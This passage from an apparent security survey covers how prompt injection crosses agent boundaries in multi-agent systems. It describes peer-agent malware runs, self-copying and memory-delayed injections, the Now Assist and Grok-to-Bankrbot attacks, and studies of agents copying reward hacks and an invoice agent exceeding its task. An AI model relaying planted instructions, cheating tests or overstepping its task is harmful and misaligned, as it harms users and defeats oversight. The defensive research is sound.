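Peters-Gill and colleagues also asked whether giving each agent its own strong defence makes the whole system safe. They used CaMeL, a design that splits an agent's work between two models. One model writes the agent's plan as a short program, using only the user's instructions and other trusted information. The other reads outside text but cannot call tools. Because the first model never sees the outside text, an instruction hidden there cannot add a step to the plan.

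The researchers gave this protection to an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained an instruction from the attacker to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans. The orchestrator then included the summary, which contained the attacker's instruction, in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated everything from the orchestrator as its user's instructions, so its planning model read the attacker's text as trusted. It planned two messages, one to Julie and one to the attacker. The protection worked as designed inside each agent, but the text lost its "untrusted" label when it passed between them.

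Peters-Gill and colleagues go on to prove that this weakness is general. They consider systems in which one agent calls others as tools, and at least one tool returns text from an untrusted source. They assume that users can ask an agent to use any of its tools, and to use the result of one call in the next. Take the agent that has the untrusted tool. There are two possible cases:

- If it has an agent below it, some user request will make it call the tool and then write the lower agent's instructions using the result.
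- If it has an agent above it, some request will make the upper agent collect the result and then call the same agent again, with instructions based on that result.

In both cases, an agent makes its plan from instructions that include untrusted text, so protecting every agent separately cannot protect the system against all requests. The proof does not establish how often such requests occur. In the researchers' tests, protecting each agent separately cut the attacks' success rate to 0.5% on GPT-4.1, 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero on the other three models. The attacks that still succeeded all exploited the gap between agents, which the researchers close by sending outside text through a separate channel.

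### What the reading agent leaves out

An attacker may not need to insert an instruction. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this on Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, which can both pass work to cheaper models. The researchers added a false record to a folder of genuine ones and asked a question with two possible answers. The records described fictional events, so the models could not know the answer in advance.

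A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked the reference line that every genuine record had. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker reader was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, both were versions of GPT-5.6. The table shows how many times out of 180 the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator read the files | Weaker agent read them | Equally strong agent read them |
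|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one false expert note | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one false expert note | 0 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation by itself made little difference, since an equally strong reader was almost never fooled. The problem in these tests was that the weaker reader missed the flaws or left them out of its report. When Opus 5 opened the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing reference line every time. Haiku 4.5 included that warning in only 96 of its 180 reports. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 cases where the warning was missing.

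The orchestrator still gave the wrong answer in 21 of the 96 cases where the report included the warning, so better reports would not have solved the whole problem. Similarly, in the earlier experiments, one agent noticed a danger and refused, but the system went ahead. However, the researchers did not control what Haiku 4.5 put in its reports, and in the tests with the single false note, a missing warning did not make a wrong answer more likely.

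The harm here was a wrong answer, which is much less serious than running an attacker's code. Wang and Mannby also forced the orchestrators to delegate. The attack did not carry over to a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a quick search. Explicit instructions to the reader failed wherever the researchers tried them, but the false records succeeded without any instructions, which is a problem for defences that look for commands hidden in data. In the invoice system, a forged notice of a supplier's new bank account could do harm without instructing any agent.

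More capable worker agents can make a system easier to attack, as Liu, Holz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Capability Paradox*. They hid harmful requests in plausible professional stories, which worker agents assessed before reporting to a manager agent. Across 42,000 trials, the average attack success rate rose from 18.4% to 63.9% as the workers became more capable. The stronger workers were more likely to accept the story as legitimate, and they wrote more confident reports, which the managers treated as a reason to proceed. Wang and Mannby's conclusion that a system is about as safe as its weakest agent would suggest using a strong model wherever agents read outside text, but doing so made this attack more likely to succeed.

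The two findings may differ because the documents differed in what a reader could notice. Wang and Mannby's forgeries had visible flaws, and a stronger model was better at finding them. When they removed the flaws from a forged correction notice, both products gave the wrong answer in at least 173 of 180 runs, whether or not the orchestrator delegated the reading. A stronger intake agent would probably catch more of the clumsy forgeries, but it could also give the orchestrator a more convincing account of a good one.

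## Why do agents obey one another, and how does a compromise spread?

Control-flow hijacking succeeds only if other agents act on the report of the agent that read the malicious document, and in experiments they often do. If an agent also repeats the harmful message, the compromise can spread to agents that never read the document. How far it spreads depends on how many others each agent reaches and how often they accept what they receive.

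### Requests from a peer

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried three ways to make 18 models run malware on a test computer. In direct injection, the user's own message contained the harmful command. In poisoned retrieval, a document that the agent looked up to answer an ordinary question hid the command. In the third, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which could run commands on the computer.

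The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious text and ran each up to three times. They counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. The last column of the table, calculated from their detailed results, gives the share of model-text pairs in which the malware ran.

| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once | Pairings that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | about 74% |
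| Poisoned retrieval | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | about 58% |
| Request from a peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | about 81% |

The 100% therefore means that every model gave in at least once, and the difference between the routes is smaller when counted by pairing. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 all ran the malware when a peer agent requested it, though they had resisted the poisoned document every time.

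Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. They argue that their design isolates this trust, because the agents were otherwise built the same way. But two other things changed. The second agent's standing instructions told it that other agents would call on it for specific operations, so it had reason to expect such requests. It also received the command without the text that had surrounded it in the document. That text demanded immediate action without confirmation, which may have alerted the more careful models.

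The experiment didn't test a human user sending the same bare command to the same agent, so it can't show whether the agent obeyed because it trusted a peer or because the warning signs were gone. The second explanation is hardly more reassuring, since it would mean the first agent removes whatever looked suspicious and forwards only the harmful part. It also fits Malla and Siby's finding that a team's file agent no longer had information about the contents of the file it uploaded.

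A smaller test suggests that the second agent's tools matter at least as much as who is asking. The researchers gave three of the models only a tool for checking whether another computer responds. Direct injection and poisoned retrieval still worked, because the models added the attacker's command to the address they gave the tool. The peer request failed because the second agent picked out the address and dropped the rest. When the tool was built on a program that can start other programs, the peer request worked again.

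A specialist agent also has to obey the orchestrator to some extent, because the orchestrator assigns its work. If the payments agent questioned every request, the company would need a person to answer the questions.

### Text that copies itself

A harmful request normally stops with the agent that carries it out. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early demonstration of malicious text that spreads from one agent to the next. The text instructed an agent to abandon its task, do harmful work suited to its tools, and repeat the whole text in its output, so the next agent in the chain received a fresh copy. The text also had a space for collected data. A database agent could add private records to it, and a coding agent further along could send them to the attacker.

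The chains began with an agent that read emails, PDFs or web pages, followed by others with roles such as summariser and editor. All the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari compared global messaging, in which every agent saw the full conversation history, with local messaging, in which an agent saw only part of what came before it. They also tested a version of the attack that did not copy itself.

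With global messaging, self-copying text outperformed the non-copying version in most attacks. For scams, malware links and manipulated content, it did about 14% better on GPT-4o and 209% better on GPT-3.5. For data theft in longer chains it did slightly worse, because the agents had to reproduce the text correctly while also carrying out a complicated theft. Local messaging cut the self-copying attack's success by about 20%, since one agent that failed to repeat the text broke the chain. It reduced the non-copying version's success far more, and that version rarely got past the second agent.

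Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called LLM Tagging, in which the host puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiving model can tell it came from an agent and not from the user. On its own, tagging reduced the attack success rate by only 5%, which suggests that mistaking other agents' messages for the user's is not the only reason agents obey them.

Tagging worked much better in combination with other defences. One of these, called marking, inserts a special symbol into text from agents. Marking alone let through 76% of attacks adapted to it, but marking and tagging together stopped all of them. When tagging was combined with an instruction never to alter the user's request, 3% of attacks succeeded. These figures come from handwritten attacks on older models, and the researchers warn that automated search can find text that gets past such defences. A tag also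 identifies only the last sender, so it would not expose malicious text passed on through the intake agent's report.

The same study followed an infection through a simulated town, where agents met in random pairs and talked. The infection began with one agent whose instructions the researchers had replaced. In a town of 10 agents, everyone was infected after an average of 4.7 turns. In a town of 50, it took about 11 turns, little more than twice as long for five times as many agents. The number of infected agents rose quickly at first, then levelled off as fewer uninfected agents remained.

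This spread depended on how the agents selected memories. Before each conversation, an agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, with importance rated by a language model. The malicious text included a request for the top importance rating, and GPT-4o gave it 10 out of 10. Without that request, the average rating was 1.94, other memories outranked the text, and the infection died out after three turns.

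### Instructions that wait in memory

Memory also makes delayed attacks possible, as with the false user preference that Trail of Bits planted. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, call this logic-layer prompt control injection and define it by four functions:

- The injection function changes the agent's long-term memory, which lasts from one session to the next.
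- The trigger function looks at the memory, the time and the circumstances, such as the user's latest question, and returns 1 if the instruction should take effect and 0 if it should not.
- The stealth function measures how well the planted text escapes detection.
- The damage function describes what happens to the agent and its surroundings once the instruction takes effect.

The trigger separates this from ordinary prompt injection. As long as it returns 0, the agent works normally, and a check of its actions on the day it read the document would find nothing wrong. In practice, the trigger can be a topic. Suppose an email leads the intake agent to write in the shared notes that a certain supplier is changing banks and that the register will be out of date until the summer. Nothing happens until that supplier sends its next bill. By then the email may be weeks old, and the orchestrator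 finds the claim in the company's own notes.

Zero trust checks who may read or write the notes, but in this case every agent involved has permission. Huang and colleagues therefore extend it to the memory itself, giving each entry a source and a trust score as well as its content and date. This helps only if the recorded source is the stranger's email, not the intake agent that wrote the note.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how well such instructions survive by simulating people with personal assistants. Each assistant had a private memory and no way to contact the others, but their users exchanged files. One assistant read a poisoned report and stored the instructions in it. When its user later asked for an unrelated document, the assistant copied the instructions into that document, and any assistant that read it could store them too. The instructions also had each assistant send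 its new files through the attacker's online service, which inserted a clean copy of the instructions to keep the text from degrading.

The researchers tested this in 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 assistants. The table shows the average share of assistants that adopted the attacker's goal, and how often the attack survived four successive handovers, counting the one from the poisoned report as the first.

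| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs that reached the fourth handover |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |

Clearing an infected assistant's memory did not end an outbreak, because the files stayed in circulation. In a larger simulation, one file was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Developing the attack for the more resistant models took many test jobs, about 4,000 for GPT-5.6 Luna alone. The attack also needed assistants that could send files to any internet address. A list of permitted addresses would block the attacker's service, so the assistants would have to copy the text from memory, which they do less accurately. Screening memory before it is saved also looks promising. A classifier caught every infected entry from the main attack, though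 it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

Whether a message spreads also depends partly on where the agent stores it. Many personal agents have a file that the host loads into their standing instructions at the start of every session, and some hosts let the agent edit it. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found that agents with a self-spreading message in this file infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% when the message was in any other file, mostly because the agent ignored it after restarting. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked the equivalent file in OpenClaw, a widely used system for running personal agents. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. The controls that could break the cycle of infection were switched off in every public configuration they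 examined.

### Cheating without an attacker

Bad behaviour can also spread when nobody has written a malicious instruction. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Their instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told them to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

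Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, the agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

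Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as a kind of permission, and that any visible cheat, even a rejected one, shows other agents a method that passes the test.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours, so part of that difference could come from problems or rounds in which cheating was more common anyway.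 The smaller experiments are better evidence of cause and effect because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

The first cheater in each network was planted, so the networks show how cheating spreads but give little evidence of how it starts. A case at Google DeepMind provides some. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent in a swarm working on mathematical proofs found that it could make an unproven claim trivially true by redefining the symbols in a theorem. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

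Contagion may not explain every such case. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents that picked up exploits from a message board probably would not have found it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have given them a justification for cheating more than it made them inclined to cheat.

The main security lesson of Vaid's study is that agents can pass a bad practice to one another through ordinary work. An attacker who got one bad example accepted into a shared record might not need to write any instructions, as with Wang and Mannby's forged records. However, Vaid's study did not test such an attack. The cheat helped the agents pass the tests, as they had been asked to do. Most attackers want something that doesn't help with the task, such as a payment to a stranger, and agents would have less reason to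 copy it.

The effect also had limits. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a colleague's accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In teams, a warning worked far better before the cheat was accepted than afterwards.

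### When does a compromise grow?

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. A simple version for agents is

R = k × p

where k is the number of other agents that a compromised agent contacts, and p is the share of them that accept the attacker's text and pass it on. If R is above 1, each generation of compromised agents tends to be larger than the last. If R is below 1, the compromise dies out.

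Suppose each agent has four contacts. An experiment on keeping outside text from steering a workflow found acceptance rates of 31% and 2.8%. At 31%, R, the average number of agents each compromised agent goes on to compromise, is 4 × 0.31 = 1.24, and one compromised agent leads on average to 8.6 newly compromised agents in the tenth generation. At 2.8%, R is 4 × 0.028 = 0.11, and one compromised agent leads on average to about 0.13 further compromised agents in total, or one for every eight agents initially compromised.

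These are averages, and chance matters a great deal at the start. Even at 31%, a compromised agent has a 23% chance of reaching none of its four contacts (0.69^4). Repeating the calculation for every later generation gives about a 54% chance that the compromise dies out by itself, even though R is above 1. An attacker who can plant several documents has several chances to start a compromise that spreads.

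Papadopoulos and colleagues use an equivalent rule, that a message tends to spread if each agent has more than 1/p contacts. That means at least four contacts when p is 31% and at least 36 when p is 2.8%. Thirty-six is a lot for a workflow but not for a document that a whole department reads. In their experiments, adding a short warning about self-spreading messages to an agent's instructions brought p close to zero, even when they tried to develop messages that could overcome the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune without the warning, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

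The formula assumes that contacts are independent, so one agent's refusal doesn't help predict what the next will do. That is doubtful when all the agents run on the same model. Shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster (*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). In the extreme case, 2.8% of malicious texts work on every agent and the rest work on none. The average acceptance rate is still 2.8%, but R is 4 for a text that works. An attacker with access to the same model can test texts in advance and send only one that works.

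It also assumes that every contact is a new agent. Where messages go both ways, one of an agent's four contacts is usually the agent that compromised it, which leaves three new ones. At 31%, R then falls to 0.93 and the compromise dies out. Clustered groups have even fewer new contacts, because an agent's neighbours are often linked to each other and have already seen the text. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when they were clustered, although the experiment was too small to be confident of the difference.

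Hubs have the opposite effect. In a large, randomly linked network where 90% of agents have two contacts and 10% have 22, the average is still four. But more than half of all links lead to a hub, so an agent reached through a random link has on average 12 further contacts. At 31%, R is about 3.7. At 2.8% it is 0.34, which is still below 1 but three times the simple estimate.

Simulations show the same tendency. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which tracked unsupported claims rather than attacks, found an R of 0.86 when the agents formed a ring and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected agents. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which had 30 assistants each, those infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. More than half of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three that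 spread the infection most were each the most widely read in their run. Assistants usually adopted the text once they had read it (69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model), so the spread was limited mainly by how often clean assistants came across infected files. Screening the most widely read files first would therefore give the most protection for the effort.

A low R prevents an epidemic, but many workflows are so small that an attack can succeed without one. In the four-agent invoice system, the attacker needs only the right agent to accept. At an acceptance rate of 2.8%, a compromised agent with four independent contacts still has about an 11% chance that at least one of them will accept.

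## Has this happened in deployed products?

Attackers have used planted text against deployed agents, and at least one of them stole money. But among the cases made public by December 2026, only one clearly shows an agent passing an attacker's instruction to a second agent that then acted on it. Researchers have also demonstrated this kind of handover in a business product that companies already use. A demonstration in a shipped product shows that its actual settings allow the attack, but only a real attack shows that someone found the method worth the effort. Most of the experiments described so far are weaker evidence than either, because the researchers built the systems they attacked. Unit 42, for instance, wrote its share-buying assistant for the test, although Invariant Labs' email attack used a real product, Cursor.

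### One agent recruits another in Now Assist

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle IT faults and staff requests, each of which becomes a ticket. Its Now Assist feature adds agents that read tickets and act on them. In November 2025 AppOmni, a company that sells security for online business software, published an attack in which a harmless-looking Now Assist agent brought in a more powerful one. Aaron Costello, who led the research, relied on agent discovery, the function that lets these agents find and call each other without anyone having joined them in a workflow. Three default settings made it available:

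- Both language models that customers could choose for Now Assist supported discovery.
- Agents published to the same channel, such as the standard chat window, automatically joined the same team.
- Every agent became discoverable when an administrator published it.

An administrator who published two agents for unrelated jobs had therefore let each call the other, often without realising it. When a task needed another agent, a background orchestrator searched the team for the most suitable one.

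Costello tested this with two agents that come with the product. One sorts tickets and can read them, and the other can read, create and change records in many of the system's tables. Only an administrator could use the channel where they ran. The attacker was an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. The attack went as follows:

1. The ordinary user filed a ticket with an instruction in its description. Any agent reading the ticket was first to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it could not do so itself.
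2. An administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the new ticket.
3. The sorting agent could not change records, so the orchestrator brought in the record-management agent.
4. That agent read the confidential ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

Both agents used the administrator's privileges. Unless a company configures them otherwise, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who starts the conversation, even if someone else wrote the text they read. The access rules would have stopped the ordinary user from opening the confidential ticket, but they allowed an administrator to. The second agent was more powerful because its tools let it write to records as well as read them. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to send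 the contents of records to an outside address.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. AppOmni gives no success rate and reports no attack of this kind on a customer. AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the finding, because on 19 November it launched a product to detect and block such attacks.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that certain default settings were meant to produce it. This leaves customers responsible for changing the settings, which they can do only if they know the settings exist.

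AppOmni recommends supervised mode, in which a person approves each change to a record and each email. According to Costello, the attack works only when the tools run without such approval. AppOmni also advises putting agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one job. An agent that reads strangers' tickets then cannot reach an agent that changes records, although an attacker can still misuse whatever tools remain in its team.

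### Flaws in other products

Most of the other flaws found in shipped products affect one agent at a time. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* describes two in Claude Code. One let a setting hidden among a project's files run an attacker's command as soon as a developer opened the project. The other let an attacker route the developer's session through another server and collect access keys. Both came from specific software faults, which have since been patched. Now Assist had no equivalent fault to patch, because its agents were working as designed.

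Browsers with built-in agents are another target because the agents act inside accounts where the user is already logged in. Check Point Research cites a controlled test in which one malicious calendar invitation led Perplexity's Comet browser to reveal a user's saved passwords. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

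### Mandiant's cases and tests

Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins at other companies, covers two kinds of attack in its September report, *AI risk and resilience* (2026): attacks on agents, and attacks by criminals who use their own agents, for example to look for weaknesses or collect passwords. The second kind gets more publicity. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports one case, and Check Point describes a single attacker who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Such cases show what an attacker's agents can do, but not whether an outsider can turn a company's own agents against it.

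In March 2026, Mandiant responded to numerous incidents linked to a group it calls UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, which tampered with software that other companies install. Among other methods, the group used prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and the language models that some companies use to scan code for threats. These scanners are hard to protect from hostile text because they have to read it to detect threats. Mandiant doesn't report how often the injections worked.

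It gives more detail about an intrusion at an unnamed software provider. The attacker took over an active session of an AI coding assistant on a developer's computer, and the assistant recommended an outside software package that the attacker had poisoned. After the recommendation was accepted, the attacker installed a credential-stealing program, collected access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub, and released the Shai-Hulud worm into about 100 of the company's code repositories. The worm stole passwords, keys and product source code. The attacker then poisoned a package published under the company's own name, which infected another employee who downloaded it.

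An AI assistant helped the attacker get in, but conventional malware spread the attack, and Mandiant describes no second agent. The defences it recommends are also largely conventional. Mandiant advises companies to check every package an assistant suggests against an approved list, and to keep long-lived credentials where the assistant cannot read them.

Mandiant also attacks clients' systems at their request. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such test, on an internal assistant that managed a company's code and its automated release process. The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant then copied sensitive internal code to that repository.

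The company had a list of approved internet domains, but GitHub was on it. Such a list gives little protection when the attacker can open an account on an approved site. The list would also have to name the permitted accounts or repositories.

### What the figures on attempts count

The most striking evidence that attempts are increasing comes from Check Point Research, which reports that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all prompts observed in May. The company concludes that indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives in a document or web page instead of the user's message, is becoming an operational threat.

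The original chart plots only the median rate at which Check Point's security products flagged prompts as malicious in each month from January to May, with separate lines for short and long payloads. The rate for short payloads stayed roughly level while the rate for long ones rose. The chart doesn't show how many of the flagged prompts came from attackers, how many reached an agent that could do harm, or how many succeeded.

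The link to indirect injection is an inference from length, since text hidden in web pages and documents tends to be longer than text typed into a chat. The inference is reasonable, but Check Point Research also notes that prompts grew longer as customers adopted agents and fed them more outside material. Some of the increase may therefore reflect more long text passing through the filter, including harmless text that it flags by mistake.

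A scan of the public web, cited by Check Point Research, covered 1.2 billion addresses and found about 15,300 hidden instructions for AI systems, or roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that human visitors never see. Many of the people responsible were not criminals. Some wanted to make AI tools malfunction, while marketers and website owners wanted the tools to describe a product or company more favourably. Separate research confirmed ten cases aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing API keys.

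Large, legitimate companies may also plant such text. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been prompting agents to send it data from the user's computer and their own operating instructions. The company said this was a measure against abuse of its services and promised to stop. A count of injection attempts would presumably include these prompts as well as those sent by thieves.

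Researchers who reviewed attacks from the last quarter of 2025 found that instructions hidden in outside content often succeeded after fewer tries than instructions typed to the model, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026*.

### From Grok to Bankrbot

The clearest case of one agent passing an attack to another is a theft on 4 May 2026. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people who tag it on the social network X. Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions that people request in ordinary language, including in posts on X. Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the service. Grok's account had one, and no one at xAI administered it, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Bankrbot could therefore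 treat anything Grok posted as an order to spend from that wallet.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X:

1. The wallet received a digital membership token that widened its right to make transfers. BeInCrypto describes the token as a gift from the attacker.
2. The attacker tagged Grok in a post that contained a message in Morse code.
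3. Grok translated the message and published it in plain English. The translation tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send tokens.
4. Bankrbot treated Grok's post as a command and sent 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB to the attacker.

The tokens were worth between $155,000 and $200,000. Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, reported that 80% of the money had come back and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. The attacker's post no longer exists, so its exact wording is uncertain, but the transfer is recorded on a public blockchain.

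Grok did not need a payment tool for this. It decoded a puzzle, a routine task for it, and Bankrbot received a request from the account that controlled the wallet. Checking the sender's identity would not have helped, because Grok had written the post.

In March 2025 Grok issued 17 new cryptocurrencies through Bankrbot, one of which reached a market value of $30 million, and Bankr's developers cut off Grok's access, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025). An earlier version of Bankrbot also had a rule to ignore Grok's replies, to prevent one language model from passing an injection to another, but the developers left the rule out when they rewrote the agent.

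After the theft, Bankr added a stronger block on Grok's account. It also reminded wallet owners that they can restrict their API keys and stop Bankrbot from acting on replies posted on X. The block covers only Grok, so another chatbot that has a wallet and repeats text in public could presumably cause the same problem. CryptoSlate argues for spending limits, lists of approved recipients and human confirmation, which would apply to requests from any account.

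### The Cline release

An incident at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, involved two agents that did not exchange messages. On 17 February 2026, an unknown attacker published an unauthorised version of the tool on npm, a public registry from which developers install software. This version also installed OpenClaw, the system for running personal agents, without asking the user. It was available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports about 4,000 downloads.

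The attack reportedly began with the title of a bug report. Cline used an agent running on Claude to sort its bug reports on GitHub. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that any GitHub user could trigger the agent by filing a report, and that the agent had permission to run commands and edit files. According to the AI Incident Database, the attacker used prompt injection on the agent, then tampered with stored files that Cline's automated jobs reused, which gave the attacker access to the credentials for publishing new versions.

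Cline deprecated the release and revoked the stolen token the same day. It found no evidence that the attacker had exposed users' data, and it described OpenClaw itself as harmless. The damage could have been much worse, because the attacker could have installed any program. The attack reached Cline's users through a stolen token and an ordinary software package, and OpenClaw did not act on anything the sorting agent wrote. The incident was therefore a compromise of one agent followed by a conventional attack on the software supply chain.

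### Why so few cases are on record

Such attacks are probably still rare. Google Cloud, summarising Mandiant's investigations of break-ins in 2025, attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures and does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. Sophos (2026), a security company with more than 625,000 customer organisations, describes the evidence for entirely new types of attack as "limited rather than absent". Attackers who can get in with a stolen password have less reason to study how a company's agents work together.

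The known cases were also unusually easy to see. Grok's post and the payment were both public, and Cline's unauthorised release was available to anyone who installed the tool. An attack inside a company might leave less obvious evidence. In the Now Assist demonstration, the agents read one ticket and updated another with an administrator's privileges, as they might in normal use. A customer that noticed the problem might well blame its own settings, because ServiceNow considers the behaviour intended.

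Investigators also need records of which agent did what. In *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents*, Jones (2026) reports a warning that non-human identities, the accounts that programs and agents use, are becoming too numerous for existing systems to track. Google Cloud also notes that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, while some intruders have stayed in a network for nearly 400 days. An instruction planted in an agent's memory could likewise take effect after the company has deleted the log showing its source.

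## Why can an attack succeed when every access check passes?

Access checks establish who is making a request and whether a policy allows it, but not what led the agent to make it. An attacker can plant text that leads an agent to make a request the policy allows. In the Now Assist demonstration, for example, both agents had the administrator's permission for everything they did.

### The invoice attack, check by check

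Suppose the company in the invoice example has followed all the usual zero-trust advice. Each of the four agents has its own short-lived certificate and uses mutual TLS to contact the others. A policy enforcement point controls access to every agent and to the mailbox, the register and the bank connection.

An attacker emails a €4,200 bill in the cleaning firm's name, with a note that the firm has changed banks. In the attachment, the attacker also claims that the supplier register is offline and that the accounts department has already confirmed the new account. All of this is false, but the orchestrator acts on it without checking the register.

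The email itself faces no access check, because anyone may write to the mailbox. Four requests then pass through enforcement points. In each case, the device is a company server with current security updates, and the session is the one the accounts employee opened that morning to pay the week's invoices. The identity and the permission differ:

| Request | Identity | Why the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
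| Open the email | Intake agent | It may read the invoices mailbox |
| Report the bill and the notice | Intake agent | It may send reports to the orchestrator |
| Ask for the payment | Orchestrator | It may call the payments agent |
| Pay €4,200 to the new account | Payments agent | It may pay up to €10,000 to the account named in the request |

All four access checks gave the correct answer under the company's policy. Without the attack, the log would look almost the same, except that it would show a different account number and a query to the register. The missing query raises no alarm because an enforcement point checks only the requests that reach it. The fault is that a stranger's email led the orchestrator to request the payment without checking the account.

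An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that finds the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within policy, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which is not part of the agent's task.

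In *Agentic AI breaks zero trust*, Herbert, who works for the identity software company Strata Identity, concludes from a similar imagined case that a check must cover an agent's reason for requesting access as well as its identity. That reason is hard to find out. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock warns that the text an attacker uses to influence a model's actions can also influence the model's account of them.

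### From access control to non-interference

Access control checks that a request comes from an authenticated party and that policy permits it. It doesn't account for what an agent has read, which can affect any request the agent makes.

Many agent systems don't provide even the ordinary guarantee that an agent stays within the authority it received. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found that three of four popular frameworks had no way to enforce this limit, and the fourth could enforce it only partially. In these frameworks, the model's output determined how far its authority went.

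The guarantee missing from access control concerns influence. For a fixed user task, changing the untrusted input must not change which privileged actions the workflow takes. A privileged action is one that could do harm, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider. Computer scientists call this property non-interference, and *AgentSecBench* (2026) adapts it to agents. Let t be the user's task together with all trusted data, let u be the untrusted text, and let P(t, u) be the ordered list of privileged actions that follow. Non-interference requires that, for every t and any two texts u and u′,

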